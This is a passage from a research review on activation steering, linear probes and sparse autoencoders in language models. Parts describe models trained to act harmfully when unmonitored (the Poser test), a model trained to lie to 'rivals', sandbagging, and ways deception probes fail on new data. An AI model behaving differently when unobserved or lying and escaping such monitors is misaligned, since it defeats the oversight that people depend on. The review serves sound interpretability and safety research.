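The worst method was also a trained constant, the supervised steering vector, which Wu and colleagues optimised only to make the example answers more likely. This seems to contradict Gröger and colleagues, who report that their trained shift scored 0.87 on the same benchmark with the smaller Gemma model, against 0.21 for the mean difference. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues rescaled their vector when steering, since Gröger and colleagues found that their shifts lost half their effect at about 0.6 or 1.9 times the trained length. Gröger and colleagues also trained a vector at every layer, whereas Wu and colleagues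 steered at one layer at a time. Training a constant therefore doesn't guarantee that it will steer well, and how researchers train and apply it can matter more than whether they train it.

Prompting performed best overall, mainly because of its lead in the larger model. This doesn't establish that a constant vector is insufficient. A prompt can affect each token differently, but the two methods also differ in many other ways, including how much the instruction reveals about the concept. The 0.87 that Gröger and colleagues report is also higher than the 0.70 to 0.73 that Wu and colleagues obtained by prompting the same small model, although the two papers' evaluations may differ in detail.

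### A vector trained on one example

Training can also produce a useful constant vector from a single input, where there is nothing to average. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, a post about a research paper, describes a test on one model from a collection called Poser. Its creators had trained the model to choose a harmful action in fictional scenarios when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it, and a harmless action otherwise. The experiment adjusted a vector at layer 10 on a single monitored prompt until the harmful answer became likely.

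On test prompts, adding the best such vector changed the model's choice from harmless to harmful in 93.4% of cases, and subtracting it changed the choice from harmful to harmless in 83.4%. Poser had earlier tested an averaged vector, also computed from monitored prompts alone, which led to harmful choices whether it was added or subtracted.

The choice of training example made a large difference, and the figures above are for whichever of several vectors did best on the test prompts, so they overstate how well the method typically works. Still, among the longer vectors, the median one also worked well. Training on one prompt favours any change that makes the target answer more likely there, even if it would be useless elsewhere. Such vectors often worked on other prompts too, which suggests that the model uses a shared direction when it chooses between harmful and harmless actions. It is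 less clear that the same would happen with behaviours that nobody deliberately trained into a model so uniformly.

### Vectors that change with the input

The methods so far apply one set of vectors to all inputs, which *IDEEA* (2026) calls a central limitation of ordinary steering. *Where to Steer* (2026) distinguishes methods that instead decide for each input whether to steer, which vector to use, or at which layer to add it. Jumle's memory system decides whether to steer. It added a stored vector only when the topic matched, so about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts stayed exactly the same, compared with 6–10% when it added the vector every time. The topic check prevented side effects but did not help the model use facts.

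Computing a separate vector for each input takes more computation than reusing an averaged one. *Nudging Hidden States* (2026) steers models that answer spoken questions. It runs each new question with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and uses the difference as the steering vector. It also builds a shared vector by averaging such differences over other questions.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) uses a vector that depends on the input in a simpler way. The method selects individual numbers within an activation and changes each in proportion to its current value, so the same settings produce a different change for each input. On commonsense and mathematics questions, Gemma 2 9B reached an average accuracy of 83.96%. Replacing the variable change with the mean activation difference lowered this to 82.05%, while choosing the numbers at random lowered it to 79.08%.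 Adapting to the input helped somewhat, but choosing where to steer mattered more. The gain of about two points from adapting could also be due to the mean difference being a poor fixed vector, in which case a trained one might have closed the gap.

Gröger and colleagues provide a better test because they compared trained constant shifts with trained adapters, which can treat each input differently. Averaged over 17 tasks and 18 models, accuracy on evaluation questions was 0.620 for the original models, 0.745 with an adapter and 0.746 with a constant shift. On these tasks, which range from text classification to expert-level questions, adapting to each input did not improve average accuracy over a constant shift.

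They also replaced each adapter's output with its mean over inputs, which kept 85% of the improvement on these tasks. Subtracting the mean instead, so that only the variation between inputs remained, kept 61%, and other ways of removing the mean kept 75% and 84%. Either the constant part or the varying part could therefore produce most of the improvement on its own, which means the adapters contained redundant routes to the same answers.

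High directional agreement among an adapter's changes is weak evidence of a general feature. The changes made by the trained adapters had an average cosine of 0.91 with their own mean, but adapters with random weights reached 0.84. An adapter multiplies activations by a matrix, and activations share a large offset, so the results tend to point the same way even if the adapter has learned nothing. The trained constant works on new questions, which is much better evidence that the same change can work across inputs.

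A constant was clearly not enough in one case, when Gröger and colleagues tested an early version of OLMo 2 7B that had trained on only 9 billion tokens. Adapters could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while trained shifts managed only 7 or 8 and the mean of an adapter's output managed none. By 105 billion tokens, constants did about as well as adapters. Gröger and colleagues infer that a constant works only once the model has acquired the underlying ability, and that before then an adapter has to supply the processing that differs from input to input.

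A later model may still vary its response to a prompt even when a constant vector could produce the same behaviour. Gröger and colleagues found that the effect of examples in a prompt depends more on the input than an adapter's effect does, and that the examples' mean effect is nearly perpendicular to the mean of the adapter's output. This may help explain why vectors extracted from prompts steer so much worse than trained ones. A prompt's effects rely on attention to its text, so their average need not resemble the constant vector that would produce the same behaviour without that text.

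## Steerability across training checkpoints, model sizes and model families

Gröger and colleagues found that constant vectors could make a later OLMo checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) write in scripts that the vectors could not produce in an early one. This fits the idea that steering improves as a model learns more general features. If so, vectors should start to work at some point during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. They may also work better in larger models, which usually generalise better. Steering does seem to improve during pretraining, but the results on model size conflict, and many things besides a model's features change with training and size.

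### When steering starts to work

*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) steered a series of checkpoints from Crystal, an open model with 7 billion parameters. During pretraining, a model only continues text and doesn't reply to a user. Given the message "You are stupid, I do not like you anymore", one checkpoint produced a notice about a band's new album. The researchers therefore briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on the same dialogue data before steering it.

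They tested six emotions as follows:

1. Pair short scenarios that evoke one emotion, such as anger, with scenarios that evoke another.
2. Record the activation at the last token of each scenario and subtract within each pair.
3. Take the first principal component of the activation differences as the steering vector. This differs from the mean, although She and colleagues say that the mean can give similar separation scores.
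4. Add the vector at the last ten layers while the model answers a prompt.
5. Ask ChatGPT to rate how strongly the answer expresses the emotion, on a scale where the steered answer of the finished chat model counts as 10.

Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through pretraining, when its effect rose sharply. Steering towards fear also worked fairly early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust worked later and more weakly. The model could write angrily when prompted well before steering could make it do so, so the delay wasn't due to an inability to produce angry text.

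For factual and reasoning questions, the researchers built steering vectors from the differences between correct and incorrect answers and measured how steering changed accuracy. Steering lowered accuracy at early checkpoints and raised it at later ones. It began to help after 65% of pretraining on a test of elementary science facts, after 90% on a reading test, and only at 98–99% on two sets of science exam questions. The last two results depend on the very end of training, so they barely establish a trend.

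### Separation along one direction

She and colleagues also measured how well each vector separated new activations, using the dot product of the vector and each activation. For anger, the scores looked like noise at every layer before 48% of pretraining, but were high in the later layers after 68%. On each of the four question sets, the checkpoint with the largest jump in score from one layer to the next was within three percentage points of the stage at which steering began to help.

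Another of their measurements relates more closely to the argument about averages. At early checkpoints, the first principal component accounted for about as much of the variation in the activation differences as each of the next few components, but later it dominated. The differences had therefore moved closer to a single line, as one would expect if the model had started using one feature for all the scenarios.

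However, each prompt named the emotion and ended with a phrase such as "The intensity of anger is:". The differences may have become more consistent because the model got better at carrying the named word forward to the last token. In experiments by Braun and colleagues, instructions in the prompt also raised agreement, but they did not improve steering. The dot product also grows with the length of the activations, so longer activations alone could raise the separation scores.

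The order in which the emotions became steerable is stronger evidence than the overall rise in steerability. At each checkpoint, all six vectors acted on the same model, so improvements in general ability or fine-tuning would not explain why anger became steerable before sadness, unless some emotions need more of either than others do.

Separation also predicts steerability in finished models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes. They compared this ratio with steerability across 38 datasets and many layers in six models. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, usually slightly higher than for directional agreement, which Braun had already found to be predictive. In synthetic data with a known feature direction, the mean difference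 aligned more closely with that direction when the ratio was higher (rank correlation 0.91). Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that a third factor could produce both good separation and good steering.

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested six models, a smaller and a larger version each of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, and the ratio predicted steerability no better in the larger ones. The ratio may also not predict steerability for every kind of behaviour. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) reports that measures of separation did not predict steering success across 50 behaviours, including personality traits and impersonations of public figures. The results may differ because Bhattarai and Alhanai used only multiple-choice questions and measured the scores of the answer options.

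### Predicting steerability from the output step

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts steerability without building a steering vector. The method relies on the logit lens and has four steps:

1. Collect prompts about one concept, each with a correct answer that is a single token, and run the model on them.
2. At every layer, convert the activation at the last token into a score for each token in the vocabulary.
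3. Count the prompt as a success for that layer if the correct answer has the highest score of all.
4. Calculate the share of successes at each layer. The highest share at any layer is the predictor.

To test the predictor, Billa wrote 25 families of prompts in a uniform format. Each family has two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. For each family, Billa subtracted the mean activation for prompts with the first answer from the mean for prompts with the second, then added the result to the activations for prompts that called for the first answer. Billa measured success by the largest rise in the probability of the second answer at any layer. In all five models, the predictor had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with this rise across the 23 or 24 families that each model could be tested on. The uniform format was important, because the correlation was only 0.18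 across a more varied set of tasks.

Concepts that the model can't be steered on at all could inflate these figures. Suppose ten of 23 families are close to zero on both the predictor and the steering effect, and the other 13 are higher on both, but with no relation between the two among those 13. The expected rank correlation would still be about 0.74, even though the predictor would be useless for choosing among the 13. Billa checked for this by keeping only the families with a predictor above 0.1.

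| Model | Correlation, all controlled families | Correlation, predictor above 0.1 | Families above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

The relationship still holds in three of the five models. In the other two, most of the correlation may come from the difference between steerable and unsteerable families, and with so few families, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. Billa describes the remaining correlation as strong in the larger models, but it is strongest in the smallest model.

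### Why the predictor works

Adding a vector to an activation changes the output by roughly the result of applying the model's final step to the vector alone. Steering should work if that result gives the target answer a high score. In Gemma 2 2B, the concept family of odd and even numbers had a fairly high predictor value of 0.27, but steering had almost no effect. The final step, applied to the steering vector, ranked "odd" below 13,000th in the vocabulary.

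Steering can fail at a layer even when a linear probe separates the classes well there. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear probe distinguished the target answer from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including layers where steering did nothing. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the probe's most accurate layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. In the middle layers, the model may not yet have turned the concept into a form that its output step can use. Billa suggests instead that the concept is encoded nonlinearly in these layers, but the linear probe worked there too.

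This limits what the predictor can show about general features. In Gemma 2 2B, logit lens accuracy on Billa's broader tasks was zero for the first 16 of 26 layers and rose only near the end, where the right word has to emerge even if the model has only memorised the answer. A memorised association could therefore score as highly as a general feature. The predictor also depends heavily on whether the model can answer correctly. At the best layer for each task, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts the model answered correctly and at most 0.17 on those it answered wrongly.

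### Does a larger model steer better?

Billa ran the same tests on five sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained for research. A prompt family is classed as steerable here if its predictor exceeds 0.1, so the first row of the table shows how many prompt families were predicted to be steerable, not how many were successfully steered.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
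| Steerable families, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean predictor | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Mean rise in the answer's probability | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |

The number of steerable families rises with model size and then levels off at 2.8 billion parameters. The measured effect of steering more than triples between the smallest and the largest model, but it does not follow the same pattern, since it is already as strong in the 410-million-parameter model as in one 17 times that size. The predictor may rise mainly because larger models answer more of the questions correctly.

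Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the opposite trend. They used contrastive activation addition on multiple-choice questions about refusing dangerous requests, and tried every layer of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The largest effect became smaller as the models grew. They summarise the decline as

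y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is presumably the number of parameters in billions. The curve has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so a good fit is no evidence for its shape. It gives peak effects of about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08, which puts nearly all of the decline between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in larger models overwhelms the vector's effect, but there are other possible explanations. The vectors may have been weaker relative to the length of the larger models' activations, which the researchers did not report. All three models also responded more to steering away from refusal than towards it, and the researchers suggest that chat training had already pushed refusal close to its maximum. If the larger models refused more often to begin with, they had less room to move towards refusal.

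*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, measured the range of usable steering strengths instead of the peak effect. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran the tests for the post on several sizes of Gemma 3, using questions such as "What type of bird is a caracara?" (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the activation for "owl" minus the activation for "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. As the strength rose, Claude tracked how often Gemma answered "owl" and how many of five simple programming questions Gemma got wrong. The usable range, from the strength at which the false answer appears to the strength at which the model's abilities break down, was narrower in larger models. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the false answer. Two more questions, tried on the three smallest models, showed the same pattern.

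These experiments use vectors from single pairs of words, which steer inconsistently even in small models, and the author doubts their own skill at steering. The task is unusual because the vector has to override a fact. The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. If so, larger models would resist being steered into error because their recall of the answer is more robust, whether or not their features are general. In the comments, a reader who uses a different steering method, based on a model's weights, reports no clear limit between the 270-million- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3.

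Other results favour larger models. In experiments by Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, steering made the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 mention what had influenced its answers but had almost no effect on the 4-billion-parameter version. Marks and Tegmark's truth vectors may be more informative, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a clear advantage over the 13-billion one only when the vector came from both "larger" and "smaller" statements. Scale may therefore make a direction consistent across more kinds of input without making the best vector any stronger. Tests that build and apply a vector on one narrow set of prompts, as in the refusal test, would miss that benefit.

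### Differences between model families

Models of about the same size can also respond very differently to steering. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using 11 tasks that included antonyms, capitals and translation. It divided each vector's accuracy by the same model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt, which partly controls for differences in ability.

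With the settings from the original work, function vectors reached 90% of the prompt's accuracy in only 20% of combinations of model and task. Trying many strengths and numbers of attention heads raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. These figures are probably optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues kept the best result for each combination and tested function vectors on only 50 word pairs at a time. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters, but the performance of function vectors showed almost no pattern by model size or family.

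Steerability varies partly because settings that suit one model may not suit another. When the task was naming capitals, Mistral 7B's function vector had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The best layer also differed widely between models. Post-training tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse. Generality alone is unlikely to explain this, since a more general feature should help both.

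Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in design choices such as the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size and attention type, but found no pattern. The one exception was Gemma 2 9B, which behaved unlike the other models and was trained partly by distillation from a larger one. The researchers could not test the effect of training data because each model family was trained on different data.

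*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) provides some evidence that model families represent behaviours in similar ways. If they do, differences in representation are less likely to explain why families might respond differently to steering. Vectors from models with different architectures are not directly comparable, so Kim and Han described each vector by its cosine similarity to the model's activations for the same 300 reference prompts. They compared these descriptions across five families for ten properties, including refusal and sentiment. The average similarity was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and those four.

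They then averaged the descriptions from the other four families and converted the result into a steering vector for Mistral, using only Mistral's activations for the reference prompts. On two sets of prompts unlike those used to create the vector, moving from strong negative to strong positive steering raised the refusal rate by 43 and 46 percentage points. A direction derived from other models can therefore steer a new one, which suggests that separate models learned similar features for refusal.

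The figure of 0.79 is somewhat inflated, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise agreement between families. Some of the directions may also represent the source of the text. For mathematics, for example, they contrasted word problems from one test with non-mathematical questions from another. Gemma may still have the same general features despite its results. Billa's predictor, computed on Gemma 2 2B, ranked concepts by their steerability in Llama 3.1 8B almost as well as the predictor computed on Llama itself (0.88 compared with 0.91). Apparently, the same concepts can be easy to steer in different models even if the models' directions look different.

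### What changes along with generalisation

A later checkpoint or a larger model usually generalises better, but it differs in other ways that also affect steering. It has learned more, and a steering vector can't bring out an answer the model has never learned. It may also follow instructions better after the same amount of fine-tuning, which makes its steered answers more coherent and a judge more likely to rate them highly.

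Its activations may also differ in length. A vector of length 10 is a fifth as long as an activation of length 50 but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. She and colleagues got the clearest effects at a strength of about 10 in Crystal and about 3 in Amber, another 7-billion-parameter model, and did not investigate the difference. The same strength could therefore be too weak for one model and too strong for another, especially since *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* found that a trait's expression rises with strength and then falls.

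Finally, models may differ in how well they resist disturbances to their activations. If a large model's later layers correct for unusual activations, they will weaken a steering vector's effect even if the feature it represents generalises perfectly.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, shows how to control for some of this. Raj makes steering strength comparable across models by dividing the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. Raj then chooses the setting with the largest effect on behaviour among those that keep the loss of accuracy on three general tests within a fixed limit. Raj applied this method to seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and checked every chosen setting on new data. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings that involved any steering still improved the behaviour and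 stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built from shuffled labels had much weaker effects. The same controls would show whether a large model is less sensitive to steering in particular or to disturbance in general.

These measures make comparisons between models fairer, but they don't isolate the effect of generalisation. To do that, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their examples of one property, keeping the architecture, size, amount of text and final stage of dialogue training the same. If the property were patience, one model might see 10,000 different questions about delayed rewards once each, and another might see 100 such questions 100 times each. The researchers could then build a vector from new questions in each model and apply the vectors at matched relative strengths. They should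 also steer a property on which both models had the same training, such as sentiment. If sentiment responds equally in the two models but patience does not, general resistance to steering and activation length are unlikely to explain the difference.

The model with varied training would still be better at answering new questions about rewards, so this design can't fully separate generalisation from ability. Grokking could help, because checkpoints from the circuit-formation phase of the modular addition network have similar measured ability on new inputs but contain different amounts of the general mechanism. If steering vectors for particular sums worked better at each successive checkpoint, at the same strength relative to the activations, better performance on new inputs could not explain the improvement.

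## Probes and sparse autoencoders tested on new data

A probe only has to detect something that varies with the property of interest, which is easier than changing what a model does, as a steering vector must. But probes are also more prone to error, because many other things may vary with the property in the training examples. A probe that relies on one of these can rank test examples from the same dataset almost perfectly and still do little better than chance on other data.

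### The same deception probes on two new datasets

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, such as a request for investment advice. For deception, they placed each of 306 true statements, including one about Pluto's reclassification as a dwarf planet, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. They cut the last five words of each statement so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely, and the probes used only the activations for the remaining words. Those words were the same in both versions, so the probes could not tell the versions apart from the statement's wording alone.

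Each behaviour had five probes, which used either the difference of means or logistic regression and combined the tokens in several ways. The table gives the AUROC of the probe that did best on each test, which slightly inflates the results.

| Behaviour | Same kind of data | New data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar, 54 examples | 0.992 |
| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying, 742 examples | 0.706 |
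| High stakes | 0.996 | Real conversations, 2,984 examples | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | Arithmetic questions, 1,000 examples | 0.879 |

AI Liar resembles the training data in that the honest and deceptive versions of each example contain the same answer, and only the instructions make it a lie. In Roleplaying, both versions have the same instructions, and the model answers honestly in one and lies in the other. A probe that had learned to detect an instruction to deceive would do well on AI Liar but have little signal to use in Roleplaying. Bajwa and Poesio suggest this explanation, but it can't be complete, because an earlier probe trained on the same kind of pairs in a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

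The sycophancy result may partly reflect probes detecting agreement in general, since a sycophantic reply agrees with a false claim. To discourage this, Bajwa and Poesio included replies that agree with true claims, which made up 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples. If the proportion was the same in the arithmetic set, a probe that detected only agreement would still have an AUROC of about 0.86, slightly below the 0.879 they report. They acknowledge that they did not test whether their probes can distinguish sycophantic agreement from honest agreement.

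A probe could fail on new data because the model has no general feature for the property. The model may also have such a feature, but the probe learned a correlate instead, something else that varied with the property in the probe's training data. Or the model may have several features for what people call one concept, and the probe learned only one of them.

### Probes that learn the style or the instruction

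Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether deception probes in four sizes of Gemma 3 rely on correlates of deception. The main dataset has 1,000 factual questions, each answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to lie. On held-out questions, probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, robot or child, and applied the same probes. The average AUROC over the styles was 0.652 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. Kumar attributes the drop to slight differences in wording between the honest and lying answers, which the probes had learned to detect. In this account, a style instruction overwrites those differences, and larger models follow it more faithfully.

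Kumar next trained probes on the original data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The probes averaged 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Most of the larger model's increase from 0.485 probably came from a change of layer. Kumar had chosen a new layer for that model, and a probe trained there without any added styles already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, so varied training data added about 0.06. The corresponding probe in the smaller model averaged 0.916, so in this comparison the larger model was no longer at a disadvantage even without the added styles. Kumar mentions the change of layer but still attributes the whole pattern to narrow training data.

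A probe from the layer that works best on the original data may transfer badly to new data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

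Kumar's data also show that the probes detect the instruction to lie, not the lie. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model answered correctly despite the instruction. The probes separated these examples from the honest ones as well as they separated real lies (0.998 or higher in both cases). The probes trained with extra styles may have the same fault, since an instruction to lie could affect the model's activations similarly across styles. Such a probe might still help detect that someone has told a model to deceive, but it would not show which of the model's answers are false.

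### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a probe score far below chance on a deceptive model, so such a score doesn't establish that the model has learned to hide the truth. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

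Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on ally trials, where the true bit always matches the answer that the game prescribes. The labels are then identical, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" would be the same probe. Jayabahu calls this overlap in the training labels perfect aliasing. On rival trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so a probe with an AUROC of *a* for the truth has an AUROC of 1 − *a* for the prescribed answer.

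Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by rewarding it for playing the game well, until it lied on every rival trial. At the last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 when predicting the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The probes trained on both kinds had more training examples (700 compared with 350), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. But a shortage of data would tend to push a probe's AUROC towards 0.5, and 0.006 is a nearly perfect reversed ranking.

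Identical labels do not determine which of the two properties a probe will follow. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. The negated statements may be a similar case. According to Jayabahu, Bürger and colleagues found that a truth direction learned from affirmative statements mixes general truth with a second direction that depends on whether the statement is negated. Adding negated statements to the training data separated the two.

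The ambiguity also affects comparisons between models or prompts if researchers train a new probe for each one. Jayabahu gave 14 versions of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B and trained a probe on the ally trials for each version. These probes' AUROC for the truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on another version and kept unchanged, ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the new probe and the unchanged probe were both perfectly accurate on ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. A change in probe scores during a model's training could likewise come from the probe and not the model. Keeping one probe is not always better, though. A probe from the original game fell to 0.282 on a version where the model had to work out the bit, while new probes reached 1.000.

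In the original game, the prompt states the bit, so the probe might only be reading a copy of it. In the other version, the model has to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. Probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas the stated bit was readable by layer 4. However, no model lied reliably in the queue version. Jayabahu also steered the deceptive Gemma model along the direction that predicted the truth perfectly, but at most 2 in 1,000 answers became truthful.

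### Choosing the part of activation space

Adding examples that separate two properties requires knowing in advance which properties to separate. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the training data fixed and restricted which parts of the activations the probe could use. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B on the Roleplaying dataset and tested them on three others, two from an insider trading scenario and one on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

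They calculated the first 100 principal components of the Roleplaying activations, selected some of them and trained the probe on those alone.

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirmation | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Roleplaying, all activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Trained on the new data, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |
| Trained on Roleplaying, best components for the new data | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
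| Trained on Roleplaying, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |

The second row shows that the 100 components contain enough information to detect deception in all three datasets, so the original probe failed because it used the wrong direction. For the third row, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on part of the new data, and needed only 8 to 15. They present this as evidence of a small subspace (a set of directions) that transfers.

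This conclusion may be too strong. Even if deception in Roleplaying had nothing in common with deception in the other datasets, each component would still differ somewhat, on average, between honest and deceptive examples, both in Roleplaying and in the other datasets. The two differences would have the same sign in about half of the 100 components by chance. A search that uses the new labels could pick those components and produce a probe that works on both datasets without finding any general feature. If there were a shared feature, the search should pick the same components for different targets. Five components appeared in more than one of the three selections, but if selections of the same sizes (13, 7 and 14 out of 100) were made at random, about 3.5 components would appear in more than one.

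The last row is better evidence because its components were selected without using the new data. A language model read the Roleplaying examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the contrast, and rated how likely it was to generalise. The 19 components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for the insider trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. Components that the original probe weighted heavily transferred no better than the full activations. These results suggest that the probe relied mainly on features specific to Roleplaying, and that a language model could identify some of the more general features by reading examples.

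### Several features for one concept

A model may not represent all kinds of deception in the same way. Kumar tested whether probes transfer between lies told on instruction, lies told while playing a character, and statements that contradict the model's own estimated beliefs. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a probe trained on instructed lies scored 1.000 on its own data, 0.460 on lies told in character and 0.147 on statements that contradict the model's estimated beliefs. Retraining the probes at the best layer for the new data did not improve transfer on average. Kumar concludes that the kinds of deception occupy separate parts of the activation space.

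Separate features could explain the 0.460 but not easily the 0.147, because a probe for one kind of deception should score near chance on another kind with unrelated features. A score of 0.147 separates honest from deceptive answers as well as 0.853 would, but with the sign reversed. The probe must therefore be detecting something present in both datasets that correlates with deception in one and honesty in the other. This could be the length or firmness of the answer, for example. Kumar also argues against a single deception direction because the direction of greatest variance gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This argument fails because the full probe also uses a single direction and scored at least 0.998.

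*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models have both a general truth direction and domain-specific ones. A version of cosine similarity that accounts for the spread of the activations predicted how well probes would transfer between domains (R² ≥ 0.95). The general direction detected falsehoods broadly, but domain-specific directions were better for steering. The paper suggests that the general direction may be only a sum of the specific ones, which are all the model uses. For example, if three kinds of lie had perpendicular features, a probe along their sum would detect all three. But a steering vector of length 1 along the sum would move each feature by only 1/√3, or about 0.58, and the probe would miss a fourth kind of lie with its own feature.

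An average over mixed examples can therefore describe a concept well enough for detection even if the model has no single feature for it.

### Tests that distinguish the causes

The table shows what each cause of failure predicts in its pure form. Real models are likely to show mixtures.

| Test | No general feature | Probe learned a correlate | Several features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the original probe to new data | Near chance | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | Near chance |
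| Train on part of the new data, test on the rest | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Use examples where property and correlate disagree | Near chance | Scores follow the correlate | Scores follow the property, within one domain |
| Train on many varied datasets, test on one left out | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

Yoo and Skapars ran the second test, and it succeeded on all three datasets. This is evidence against the idea that Llama 3.1 8B has only example-specific features for these kinds of deception. It does not prove that the model has a feature for deception, because the new probes could have learned correlates of their own. Failure would not be conclusive either, because the feature might be nonlinear or appear in another layer. For example, testing only layer 16 of Jayabahu's Gemma would have missed the inferred bit.

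Jayabahu's rival trials are an example of the third test, which is the most direct check for a correlate but requires someone to think of the correlate first. The fourth test is the best way to distinguish a correlate from several features, provided that the correlates vary between the training sets. Kumar ran it for styles of speech, and it succeeded. Running it for kinds of deception, by training on two kinds and testing on the remaining one, would show whether the poor transfer between them comes from the model or from the probes.

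### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders use no labels, so they avoid the problem of confounded labels, but several dictionaries may describe the same activations about equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia 160M, in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Each dictionary had 32,768 entries.

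The entries have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first matched them. Each entry has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity separately for encoder and decoder vectors. They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

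By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its alignment with the closest entry in another dictionary was only 0.10. Older kinds of sparse autoencoder, which penalise activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active entries, gave more consistent dictionaries.

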